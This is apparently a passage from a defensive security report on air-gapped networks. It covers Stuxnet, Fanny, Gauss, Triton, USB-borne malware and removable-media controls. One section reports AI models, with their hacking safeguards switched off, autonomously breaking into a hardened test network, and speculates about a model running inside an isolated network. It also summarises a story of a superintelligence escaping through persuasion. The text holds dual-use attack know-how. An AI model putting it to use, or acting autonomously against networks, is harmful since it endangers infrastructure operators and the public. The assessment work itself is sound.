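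From there, contractors could carry the malware to Natanz on laptops and USB drives. Langner considers their computers far less secure than the plant, and says that no guard stopped them from connecting those computers to its most critical systems. The attackers no longer needed an agent at the site because the plant had invited the contractors in, but they gave up control over which contractor would connect an infected computer to which machine, and when.

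The attackers also gave up secrecy. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Stuxnet could spread this way because contractors had other customers, and those customers had other contractors, some of whom connected remotely to offices abroad. Langner shows that it could not have escaped from an infected controller through a programming error, as a popular story holds, because the code in the controllers had no means of infecting a computer. The zero-days that helped the malware spread also made it conspicuous, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010.

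As Stuxnet spread, infected computers with an internet connection sent the attackers their names, their addresses and whether they had Siemens' engineering software. Isolated computers could not do this, but they could pass newer versions of Stuxnet to one another, so a single USB drive could update a whole isolated network. No known channel carried results back from the controllers. However, the attackers could look for signs of Stuxnet's effect in the reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz and counted the cascades in use each quarter.

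This feedback did not give the attackers control. Langner points out that the malware had no command to remove the code from an infected controller, so they couldn't have called off the sabotage once it was in place. After Iran blocked connections to the control servers in August 2010, the attackers could no longer see or update even the computers that were online.

### How much damage it did

A common estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's then president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted damage to only a limited number. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) concluded from the IAEA's figures that, if Stuxnet had attacked Natanz, the damage was far more serious than he had admitted. The later version of Stuxnet could synchronise attacks on up to six cascades, which together hold 984 centrifuges, so one successful infection could account for the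 whole estimate. The close match suggests that this happened but does not prove it.

The inspectors counted cascades, which can go out of service for many reasons, and Iran's centrifuges had always broken down often. Langner notes that nobody outside the plant knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems visible in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The attackers designed the sabotage to look like ordinary breakdowns, so its effect is hard to measure, even for them.

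Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary. NL Times, following de Volkskrant, reports a delay of years. Langner puts it at two years and thinks that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have set Iran back further. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He also thinks the slow approach harmed the programme beyond the broken machines, by making engineers doubt their own competence and search for faults that were not there.

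In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay judged that the attack had at most slowed enrichment for a time. He contrasted this modest result with the years of intelligence work and testing behind it, and concluded that such operations slightly increase the power of strong states and do little for weak ones.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. A plant with thousands of spares can replace destroyed centrifuges and keep its output up. A two-year delay, by contrast, depends on how much Iran would have produced without the attack, which nobody can observe. The number of broken machines is therefore the firmer estimate, though it is also inferred. For judging whether an air gap will hold, how the malware got in matters more than the delay. Even if Lindsay is right about Iran's programme, the malware probably reached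 controllers that had no network connection to its makers.

### What a more capable attacker could have done without

The attackers' change of method in 2009 is the closest the case comes to testing whether skill can replace access. Better code apparently let them manage without an agent inside the plant, but contractors still had to bring their computers across the air gap to the controllers. If Natanz had kept those computers out, the four zero-days would have spread Stuxnet only around the contractors' offices.

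A more capable attacker would probably have needed less luck with the plant's layout. The 2007 code could already recognise several numbering schemes and choose on site which cascades to attack. But it was written for cascades of at most 15 stages, so it would have failed when Iran rearranged them. A more capable program might have used the new labels to work out the new arrangement and adjusted the attack to fit. It would still have been limited to the information on the engineers' computers, which did not include everything about the pipes and valves.

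Testing would have been harder to do without, particularly for the valve attack. A worn rotor's behavior under rising gas pressure depends on how well Iranian workshops made it, which even a better theorist could not learn from a manual. An attacker could tolerate some of this uncertainty by accepting a cruder result. The speed attack needed less precision, because anyone who knew the rotor's diameter, metal and normal speed could estimate the speed at which it would break.

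Much of the difficulty came from the need for secrecy, which other attackers may not share. An attacker who wants the victim to know about the attack can omit the replayed signals, the careful limits on damage and the month-long waits. Langner estimates that this would save more than half of the development cost. The saving comes from a change of aim, so attackers less skilled than Stuxnet's makers could make it too.

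Langner disagrees with Lindsay about who could repeat such an attack, and the answer depends largely on the target. Langner accepts that only a state could have built and tested Stuxnet, but he argues that ordinary power stations and chemical plants are easier to study. They use standard equipment from a few suppliers, often configured almost identically, so an engineer who knows one plant understands much of the next. An attacker can buy the same controllers, test the code on them and reuse it at many sites. For such plants, an attacker with skill and money can get much of what spies had to provide for Natanz. Lindsay's scepticism applies best to secret or unusual sites, where each attack requires fresh intelligence and the code is of little use elsewhere.

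The attackers needed someone to connect an infected computer to the controllers or open an infected file on a clean one. At Natanz, contractors did this as part of their work. The plant could have banned their laptops and kept its own engineering computers permanently on site, but Stuxnet would still have reached the controllers once an engineer copied a supplier's infected project file onto one of those computers and opened it.

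## How much an outsider can know about a target that cannot be probed

Stuxnet's makers had copies of Natanz's centrifuges to practise on and agents who could enter the plant. Code sent across an air gap has to be right before it is sent, whereas an intruder on a connected network can manage with far less knowledge of the target by trying things and correcting mistakes.

### Counting what the attacker does not know

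An assessor can measure what an attacker doesn't know about the target in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the number of possible configurations. Identifying one of N equally likely configurations therefore takes log₂ N bits.

Suppose sabotaging a pumping station depends on twenty settings, from the controller's software version to the size of a relief valve, and each has ten options, giving 10²⁰ combinations. Specifying one setting takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, so specifying all twenty takes about 66 bits.

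Feedback makes those bits far easier to get. Suppose there are 20 settings with ten options each. An intruder who can test each setting separately needs at most nine tries per setting, or 180 in all, because if nine options fail, the tenth must be right. An intruder who learns only whether the whole combination worked could need almost 10²⁰ tries. An attacker across an air gap may get one try and never learn the result.

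Attackers usually have some information to start with, though, because industrial sites buy standard products, contractors reuse their templates, and public bodies publish tenders and permits. The table shows how such material could help someone attack the pumping station. Its figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| What the attacker learns | Combinations left | Bits still missing |
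|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10²⁰ | 66.4 |
| A tender names the contractor, whose standard template fixes twelve settings | 100 million | 26.6 |
| A permit application narrows four of the other eight, all to do with pipes and valves, to two options each | 160,000 | 17.3 |
| The code can read the remaining four from an engineer's computer when it arrives | 16 | 4 |

The last step requires no advance research because the code finds the answer on site, as Stuxnet did when it chose which cascades to attack. No computer on the network records the four remaining facts, which concern pipes and valves and have sixteen possible combinations. The attacker can guess, with a one-in-sixteen chance of being right, or design a cruder attack that works for several combinations. If the attack works for M of the N combinations, the attacker needs only log₂(N/M) bits of information. For example, an attack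 that works for eight of the sixteen requires only one bit.

In practice, some values of a setting are more common than others, which helps the attacker further. If nine plants in ten leave a setting at its factory default and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine options, that setting has about 0.8 bits of uncertainty, and twenty like it have about 16. An attacker who assumed the defaults would be right about all twenty settings at 12% of such plants, and the chance of being right about at least one plant in ten is about 73%. An attacker willing to damage any of the ten therefore needs much less knowledge than one who has to hit a particular plant.

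Sixty-six bits is also little enough data to fit into nine characters of text, so a photograph of one page of settings could supply everything the attacker lacks.

### Whether intelligence can stand in for observation

A brilliant enough attacker might not need the photograph. The best-known argument for this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second, and a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 spends decades working out the physics of the senders' universe from it. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

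*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that a webcam video would not contain enough information. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. Even in a vacuum, their attraction would take five days to close a gap of half a metre, and on Earth a light breeze would have a much larger effect. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and purpose-built equipment to measure such a force. The video would also fit other theories, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were themselves generated by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Longer footage would not help much, because the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

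The two writers disagree more about how much the theory restricts anyone in practice than about the theory itself. Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, the rule behind the 66-bit calculation. He also accepts that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he objects that people who hear of a limit assume it must be close. The other writer, titotal, grants that the laws of physics are short to write down and that a real AI would see far more than a few frames.

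They also mean different things by success. Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would be considering general relativity, while titotal asked whether it could know enough to use the theory. An attacker has to meet the stricter test, because having the right configuration somewhere on a list of 160,000 is not enough to break a pump.

Yudkowsky's and titotal's arguments hold for different kinds of facts about an isolated plant. Yudkowsky is right about facts that can be worked out from physics or from the habits of engineers. For example, anyone who knows a pump's rating and the length of the pipe can calculate the pressure surge when a valve slams shut. Ralph Langner's reading of Natanz from television pictures showed how much an expert can learn from images that their owner thought harmless, and defenders probably underestimate what they have given away. But if a fitter chose between two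 relief valves according to what was in the van, an outsider could not learn the choice from any number of brochures. titotal is right about such facts, and by Yudkowsky's own point about correlation, no amount of intelligence changes that. Published evidence can also mislead, as the fake apple does, since a photograph of a control room may be staged or years out of date and an outsider cannot go and check.

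Yudkowsky's story also eventually relies on feedback. The humans plan for a very long time, but they take over the senders' world only after the senders show them how to reply and the humans gain internet access through persuasion.

### Fanny and Gauss

Some attackers have used malware to gather information about isolated networks. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a worm called Fanny in 2015 and judged that its main purpose was to map air-gapped networks. Fanny dates from 2008 and spread on USB drives through a flaw that Stuxnet used two years later. On a computer without an internet connection, it collected basic system information and saved it in a hidden area of the drive. When someone plugged that drive into an infected computer that was online, Fanny sent the information to its operators. They could also leave commands in the hidden area for the drive to carry back to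 the offline computer.

This let the operators try things and correct them as an ordinary intruder does, but far more slowly, because each round depended on people carrying a drive out and back. One round may be enough for reconnaissance, since a kilobyte holds about 8,000 bits, more than 100 times what the pumping station's settings require. However, Fanny could report only what a computer had recorded, so it could have revealed the software settings and still missed the relief valve. Operators who rely on this method learn nothing if an organisation lets drives into its isolated network but never out.

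Gauss, spying malware that Kaspersky found in 2012 mainly on computers in Lebanon, has an encrypted part whose key is not stored in the program. On each computer, Gauss tries to build the key from names it finds there. It pairs an entry from the list of folders that Windows searches for programs with the name of an installed program's folder, scrambles the pair 10,000 times and compares the result with a stored value. It does this for each pair, and the encrypted part runs only if one matches. Gauss's makers must have known or correctly guessed the names on their target, perhaps from an earlier infection, an informant or a rare piece of software that only the target used.

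Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked outside cryptographers for help in August 2012. Nobody appears to have published a decryption since, so the purpose of the hidden part remains unknown outside the operation. The analysts are better placed than an attacker across an air gap, because they can test a guess whenever they like, but they can't learn from a wrong guess how close it was. If the key depended on twenty settings like the pumping station's, a computer making a billion guesses a second would need about 1,600 years on average. Better guessing would shorten the search, but seeing the program folder on the right computer would probably shorten it more.

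### Triton's mistake

In 2017 attackers made a mistake despite having live access to their target, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They were inside the plant's network and remotely controlled a workstation that engineers used to program its safety controllers. These controllers, made by Schneider Electric, shut the process down when it becomes dangerous, and the attackers' malware, Triton, could reprogram them. FireEye, an American security company that investigated, noted that the attackers used Triton soon after reaching the workstation. It inferred that they had built and tested the malware beforehand, on equipment that is not easy to obtain.

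Each safety controller runs the same program on several processors and compares the results. During the attack the comparison failed, and the controllers put the plant into a safe shutdown, as they were designed to do. FireEye concluded that the attackers had not meant to cause the shutdown. According to US criminal charges made public in 2022, the Triton malware caused two emergency shutdowns. Engineers mistook the first, in June, for an ordinary fault, and the malware was discovered only after the second, in August.

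Triton is evidence that preparation falls short even when attackers know the exact product and can practise on it. It is weaker evidence about the most capable attackers, since better engineers might have caught the error on their own test equipment. These attackers had another chance after June because they had live access, which an air gap would probably have prevented. They also needed some luck, because the controllers have a physical key that can block reprogramming and cannot be turned remotely. Someone at the plant had left it in the position that allows changes.

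### What AI models did with feedback

AI models have recently become very good at the cycle of trying and correcting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether they could break into a well-defended target unaided. Unlike in earlier tests, it planted no weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, compromised the network in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

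Each model controlled a computer on the network with security-testing tools, but had none of the company's login details. The task, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), was to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account. The models received no guidance beyond this objective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

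A misconfigured router let the models start closer to the target than the institute had planned. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network. It plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team was there to detect and respond to intruders.

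The models also had constant feedback. They ran experiments to test hypotheses about the hardened services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in its median run, and many of these were presumably the network's replies.

This method does not work on a target that returns nothing, because a model cannot run experiments on a network it cannot reach. The model could still study published documents, look for flaws in products that its users can buy, and practise on a replica. But a replica is only as accurate as its builder's knowledge of the original, so the attacker would still be missing the same information. AISI treats its result as a minimum for what these models can do, which seems right for connected networks. For an isolated network, the result does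 not show how the attack would get in or how the model would learn what it had found.

Attackers could avoid some of this by running the model inside the target network. Zero Energy had no internet access, so the models worked without looking anything up, but they presumably ran on large servers elsewhere with a live link to the attacking computer. Behind an air gap, attackers would need either a model small enough to run on the target's own machines or a target with the hardware to run a large one. A waterworks probably lacks that hardware, but an AI company's isolated network would have plenty.

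Such a program might need to know little about a plant in advance. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cyber security services. In the firm's industrial laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a compromised perimeter, they reached a control network in just over 16 minutes. If a program can explore like that on site, its makers can leave it to discover many settings, but not facts that no computer records. Exploring a working plant is also riskier than exploring a simulation, where a failed experiment does no harm. At the Saudi plant, a failed change to a controller stopped production and eventually exposed the attackers.

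### What a defender can keep secret

The secrets that best protect an isolated network are those that malware cannot look up once it is inside. These tend to be physical facts and human routines, such as the setting of a relief valve, the position of a gauge that is not connected to the controllers, or the times when someone goes to read it. Software versions and network addresses are less useful secrets because malware can look them up, but hiding them still makes it harder to prepare code that can get in and run.

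Operators can also change details that an attacker may already know, as Iran did when it rearranged its cascades. Moving an inspection to a different hour takes almost no effort, but giving every controller a different configuration causes engineers to make more mistakes and take longer over repairs.

Keeping the design secret is harder. An operator can remove equipment names from job advertisements and check photographs before publishing them, but it cannot recall a tender from five years ago, and its suppliers and former employees know the plant as well as it does. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The same reasoning applies to a power station. An owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked plant design could take years, and the owner may never find out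 that a spy has photographed the drawings. Strict secrecy also keeps out independent reviewers who might find weaknesses before an attacker does.

An assessor should therefore judge the boundary as if the attacker already had the drawings, and treat secrecy as a way to make an attack harder and slower. Even when secrecy works, the operator may have no way to tell. Malware like Stuxnet or Gauss does no damage when it finds the wrong configuration, so a plant protected by a valve the attacker didn't expect can look just like one that nobody attacked.

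## Controlling USB drives and other removable media

Even attackers who know an isolated network well still have to get code into it, and the people who work there often carry it in on removable media, which are USB drives, discs and other storage moved by hand between computers. An assessor needs to know what malware can do with a drive, and why controls that looked sound in theory have failed.

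### How malware gets from a drive into a computer

A program on a drive does nothing until a computer runs it. For years, the easiest way to get one to run was AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program when someone plugged in the drive. Malware only had to put a small instruction file where Windows would look for it. In *Jumping the air gap*, a talk on ESET's survey of malware for air-gapped networks, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz list AutoRun among the main techniques, along with decoy files and existing files that attackers have tampered with.

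Attackers also use malicious shortcuts. A shortcut is a small file that points to a program and specifies which icon Windows displays. An attacker can give it the name and icon of a folder, so that a user who tries to open the folder starts the malware. Flaws in how Windows reads shortcuts can let the malware run without a click, and Fanny and Stuxnet both used one such flaw. ESET counted more than ten critical flaws in shortcut handling that Microsoft fixed over ten years.

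Ramsay, spying malware from 2019 and 2020, hid in files that users trusted. Schneier writes in *Ramsay Malware* that later versions attached copies of themselves to every program file on removable drives and in shared folders. Analysts believe that it crossed air gaps when somebody took one of those programs to an isolated computer and ran it. On each infected computer, Ramsay gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder for the attackers to collect.

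Malware can use a hidden area of the drive to get stolen files out, as Fanny did. Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz note that such an area can also hold extra malware modules. They describe other malware that waits until a user closes a Word document and then appends data to it. The user carries the data out inside a file that belongs on the drive, so checking the list of files would not reveal the added data.

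ESET calls these sets of malware "frameworks" because several components work together. A connected framework is one that attackers run remotely through an infected online computer. Attackers typically infect that computer through an email attachment, a link or a USB worm. When a drive comes back from the isolated network, the computer sends the attackers any data the drive has brought out.

Offline frameworks instead rely on a person on site to prepare the drive and later retrieve the stolen data from it. Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021) gives Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as examples.

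A site can defeat a connected framework by never using the same drive on both sides of the boundary. That rule doesn't stop an employee who brings in a drive for the attackers. Some attacks combine the two methods. Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz describe one in which an infected computer on the connected side loaded malware only onto drives with a particular marker, and a person then had to start it on the isolated side.

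### Agent.btz and Operation Buckshot Yankee

In autumn 2008 a worm called Agent.btz spread through US military networks, including classified ones, on the removable drives that troops used to move files. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, describes it as a variant of SillyFDC, a three-year-old worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk. Agent.btz copied itself from a drive to a computer and then to the next drive. Depending on its settings, it could also search for data and open a way in for outsiders.

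The military called its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. It banned thumb drives and similar storage from November 2008 until February 2010. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, partly because the military did not know what computers it had. General Kevin Chilton, head of US Strategic Command, asked how many were on the network and how they were configured, and could not get an answer in over a month. We Are The Mighty, a popular site about military life and history, says that the military collected thousands of drives from troops and found the worm on all of them, and that new infections did not slow until well into 2009. "All" is probably an exaggeration, but with so many infected drives in circulation, a computer could catch the worm again soon after technicians had cleaned it.

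In June 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of Cyber Command. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Buckshot Yankee had led to the order, though Shachtman writes that senior officers had already been considering such a command.

An officer who took part told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the worm had collected and whether any of it got out. The military's secret and top-secret networks had only very limited connections to the internet. Shachtman quotes an argument that without such connections, intruders could not even have known that the worm had reached Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

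That argument overlooks the USB drives, which could have carried data out of a classified network. MITRE's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, records that the worm wrote a file to every USB drive connected to an infected computer. The file held details of the computer and a log of the worm's activity. The attackers would have received it only if someone then connected the drive to an online computer that they could read, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

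Accounts of how the worm got in also differ. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worm that Wreaked Havoc for US Military* adds that somebody supposedly left the drive in a car park at the base. HelixCipher's *Agent.BTZ*, a pseudonymous blog post and the weakest of these sources, describes a soldier who used a drive on a public computer and then took it to work. Lynn is the only named official among these sources, and he does not say how the drive reached the laptop, so his account fits either story. The difference matters to an assessor because leaving a drive in the car park requires a spy near the base, while a worm can get onto a public computer without anyone planning it.

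People who worked on the case also disagree about who was responsible. Officers who had fought the worm were reluctant to call it the work of a hostile government. One told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, then added, "But who knows?" Lynn insisted that the worm was linked to a foreign intelligence service. When Shachtman asked why a spy service would use such a feeble tool, Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat, but said the damage it had done showed why the military needed a new strategy.

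By 2011, according to Dawn, experts inside and outside the US government strongly suspected Russian intelligence. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed the worm to Russian intelligence services in December 2016, according to Wikiwand, an online encyclopedia. ESET says some experts attribute it to Turla, a well-known spying group, but others are not convinced. Even if Russian intelligence wrote the worm, it may have reached Central Command by accident, because it copies itself onto every drive.

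Whoever wrote the worm, simply switching off AutoRun would have stopped it from starting when someone plugged in a drive. If there were attackers, they needed very little skill to cause 14 months of work.

### What ESET counted, and what attackers have done since

All 17 frameworks in ESET's survey, which attackers used over about 15 years, targeted Windows. More than three-quarters of them (at least 13) used malicious shortcuts or AutoRun files, either to get into the first isolated computer or to spread from it to others. Researchers discovered four of the 17 in the first half of 2020. SecurityWeek took this as proof that attackers were becoming more interested in isolated systems, but it may only reflect when researchers happened to find the frameworks, since several had been active for years before they were discovered.

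The survey includes only malware that somebody has found. Security companies discover much new malware through reports from their products, and isolated computers send none. ESET knows of three of the frameworks only from Vault 7, a leak of documents about the CIA's hacking tools, and has never had a sample of them. So the absence of Linux malware from the list is not good evidence that isolated Linux networks are safe.

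Attackers have kept using drives since 2021. GoldenJackal, a spying group with unidentified backers, stole information from air-gapped government systems in Europe at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. The earliest known attack was on an embassy in Belarus in 2019, and CPO Magazine reports that ESET believes the group returned there in July 2021. ESET made the connection only later, when it found matching tools at another European government organisation. The group customised its tools heavily for each attack, but it seems to have relied every time on drives that staff also used on internet-connected machines. The malware was probably disguised as a folder on the drive, so users ran it when they tried to open their own files.

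In December 2025 researchers found a North Korean group attacking air-gapped systems. Briefly's *North Korean APT Targets Air-Gapped Systems in Recent Campaign* reports that the group used shortcut files and disguised part of its malware as a tool for monitoring the speed of USB drives.

The TetrisPhantom attackers, whom Kaspersky described in 2023, compromised a type of USB drive with built-in encryption that government organisations commonly use, according to Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware. Their malware ran commands, collected files and used other secure drives to carry those files between computers. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* describes a highly sophisticated attack in 2024 on the software on such drives. The malicious code resembled no known malware, so Kaspersky could not say who was behind the attack.

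Kaspersky suspects that TetrisPhantom's operators also ran GoSerpent, a campaign against governments and diplomats in Southeast Asia that Kaspersky (2026) announced in July. GoSerpent is not known to have crossed an air gap. According to Kaspersky's technical account, it communicated with a remote server, and in May 2026 the attackers added a tool that took stolen data out through shared network folders. The campaign is relevant to isolated networks because how long the attackers were willing to wait affects how long a site should keep its records.

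### The Japanese army's counterfeit drives

In June 2026 the newspaper Nikkei reported, based on internal army documents, that Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, had used infected USB drives for nearly a year. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) summarises the findings. The army keeps classified information on a closed network and lets staff bring in outside data on portable storage when necessary. In March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake, it received eight drives, six of which carried malware that infected a computer as soon as someone plugged them in.

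Nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier in Itami, near Osaka, reported that a computer was running slowly. Investigators found that staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements. These figures count exposed computers, so fewer may have been infected, and they are not evidence that any data left the network.

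It is uncertain whether anyone aimed the drives at the army. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that they were counterfeits from China that sold for far less than genuine drives, and that the malware matched a strain an American company had linked to a Chinese state-backed group. The match is weaker evidence of a plot than it sounds, because USB worms spread well beyond their makers' targets. Check Point Research's *Beyond the Horizon* traced an infection at a European healthcare institution to a drive carrying malware from a spying campaign in Southeast Asia, and the institution was probably never a target. Worms can also keep spreading after the operations that launched them end. Police seized the servers behind the Retadup USB worm in 2019, yet Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) found it spreading again. The Japanese drives could have been contaminated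 by an infected computer in a counterfeiter's workshop as easily as by a spy.

The army's controls failed in either case. In July the Japanese government announced an audit of how local governments use USB drives, according to *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit* (Seo, 2026).

### Five controls and the cases that test them

Disabling USB ports is the strongest measure, since a computer with no working USB port cannot be infected by a USB drive. ESET (2021) calls it "the ultimate protection" and suggests that sites that can't stop using USB drives leave ports working only on the machines that need them.

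The US ban of 2008 was weaker because it relied on people to obey it, and the military relaxed it after 15 months. In September 2011 the military's monitoring software detected a virus in the cockpits from which pilots remotely flew Predator and Reaper drones, where it recorded every key they pressed. F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) reports that the virus may have spread from a public network on flash media. If it did, the ban, which by then allowed exceptions, failed to stop it. Keyboards and mice often need USB ports too, so an assessor should plug a harmless drive into a supposedly disabled port and see whether the computer accepts it.

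A site that needs drives can allow only approved ones. Guidance from AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, told users to request a waiver before connecting a USB device, and warned them about music players, e-book readers, phones and cameras as well as thumb drives. Attackers have got past device approval in two ways. Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, points out that the Japanese drives arrived during a disaster and entered use without going through standard procurement. TetrisPhantom compromised drives of a kind that governments had already approved.

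Software that accepts only drives on an approved list would have blocked the Japanese drives, unless someone under pressure had added them to the list. It would not block a genuine, approved drive that had picked up malware on another computer. Staff are most likely to accept outside equipment during an emergency, so a site should keep a stock of approved drives for emergencies.

The third control is a scanning station, a separate computer that checks each drive for malware before it is connected to the isolated network. Japan's army required scans when a drive arrived and again during use, but the infection still lasted for 11 months. At least one security company already knew the strain, so a well-maintained scanner should have had a good chance of finding it. Perhaps the scanner was out of date or staff did not always run it. An assessor can check for both problems by looking at when the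 scanner was last updated and comparing its records with the number of drives in use.

Even a scanner that works properly can miss malware designed to evade it. The malware that reached the European healthcare institution included a way to bypass SmadAV, an antivirus program popular in Southeast Asia. Copying only the needed files onto a clean drive that stays inside the site is safer. This leaves behind rogue shortcuts and hidden storage areas, but malware inside a needed document still gets through. ESET also recommends setting Windows to block programs from running directly from removable drives. This stops a decoy program but not a document that exploits a flaw in Word, because Word runs from the computer.

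Write-once discs can carry malware into an isolated network, but once a computer has written and closed one, malware on that network cannot add stolen files or feedback for the disc to carry out. The AFCENT guidance told staff to move files on CDs, DVDs or floppy disks, and to scan the CDs and DVDs first. Floppy disks and rewritable CDs lack the main advantage of write-once discs because any computer can write to them again. The control also depends on keeping blank discs and disc writers away from the isolated machines. ESET's survey gives little evidence of how well discs work in practice, because all 17 frameworks used USB drives. Discs may be harder to exploit, or too few targets may have used them for attackers to bother.

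Investigators can trace an attack if transfer logs record which drive went into which computer and when, but logging does not stop the attack. These records are of limited use without an inventory of computers, as the response to Agent.btz showed when Chilton's staff could not say how many computers they had to check.

Attackers can also wait until a site deletes its logs. Kaspersky says GoSerpent's operators installed their first program and then did nothing for weeks, to outlast the period for which organisations usually keep logs. In a case like Japan's, a site that kept its logs for 90 days would have lost the records of the first eight months by the time anyone noticed. Transfer records take up little space, so a site can keep them for years.

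### How many attacks needed a zero-day

A zero-day can let malware start without tricking anyone, but many attackers have managed without one. ESET's counts do not show exactly how many, because they group frameworks by how the malware starts, not by whether a flaw was new at the time. At least 13 frameworks used shortcuts or AutoRun. Some of these exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not fixed, while others used Windows features as designed. Researchers also had to estimate when some frameworks were active, so it is not always clear whether a flaw was still unknown when attackers used it.

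Individual cases give a partial answer. Since 2018, for example, the security company Trend Micro has tracked USBferry in attacks on the physically isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine armed forces.

| Malware | What made it run on the next computer | Zero-day needed for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Fanny (2008) | A flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts | Yes |
| Stuxnet (2010 versions) | The same flaw | Yes |
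| Agent.btz (2008) | AutoRun | No |
| USBferry (tracked since 2018) | A decoy program | No |
| Ramsay (later versions) | An infected program that a user ran | No |
| GoldenJackal's tools (from 2019) | Probably a program disguised as a folder | No |

Malware that a collaborator starts by hand needs no flaw either. Six cases are too few to give a reliable proportion, but most of these attacks could still have worked at a site whose software had no unknown flaws. Attackers can also use old flaws, because isolated computers miss software fixes.

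Attackers who rely on habits and old flaws could still gain from greater skill. Z3r0n37 and Alberto247 (2026), in *usb2shell*, describe a Linux flaw that let a specially made USB device take full control of a computer without anyone logging in or clicking on anything. The flaw was in code that examines a new storage device before any files appear. Scanning the files would therefore come too late, and an unpatched scanning station running Linux could be the first computer compromised.

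The researchers, from the Italian security company Drivesec, found the flaw on 26 August 2026 and were running commands on a real computer two days later. An AI code reviewer had already reported the same flaw. As AI models improve, both attackers and the people who fix such flaws can expect to find more of them.

With enough such flaws, an attacker would no longer need to trick a user into opening a file, and scanning would be much less useful, but somebody would still have to plug the device in. This attack also needed special hardware, whereas connected frameworks use whatever drives people already carry. An infected office computer could not have spread the attack by copying files to an ordinary drive, so the attacker would have had to get the device itself to the target computer.

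Until computers can take the fix, Drivesec recommends removing USB storage support from those that do not need it, or setting Linux to ignore any device that is not on an approved list. The fix has existed since September, but someone has to carry it to an isolated computer, quite possibly on a USB drive, and the computer stays vulnerable until then.

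## Estimating how often people will carry an attack across

Controls on removable media depend on the people who handle the drives. Researchers have measured part of this human risk by leaving drives where strangers would find them.

### What finders do with a lost drive

The best-documented experiment took place at the University of Illinois in April 2015. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives in car parks, corridors, classrooms and other places on campus (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, 2016). The files looked like ordinary documents and photographs but were web pages, each containing an image stored on the researchers' server. When a finder opened a file, the computer fetched the image, which let the researchers record the opening without running a program on the finder's machine.

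Finders opened files on 135 of the drives, or 45%. They took 98% of the drives, which the researchers treat as the upper limit on the share plugged in, since someone could have plugged in a drive without opening a file. But the researchers also report that people returned 36 drives without connecting them, which lowers the limit to about 86%. The 45% figure applies to malware that a user has to open, and malware that runs as soon as someone plugs in the drive could succeed more often.

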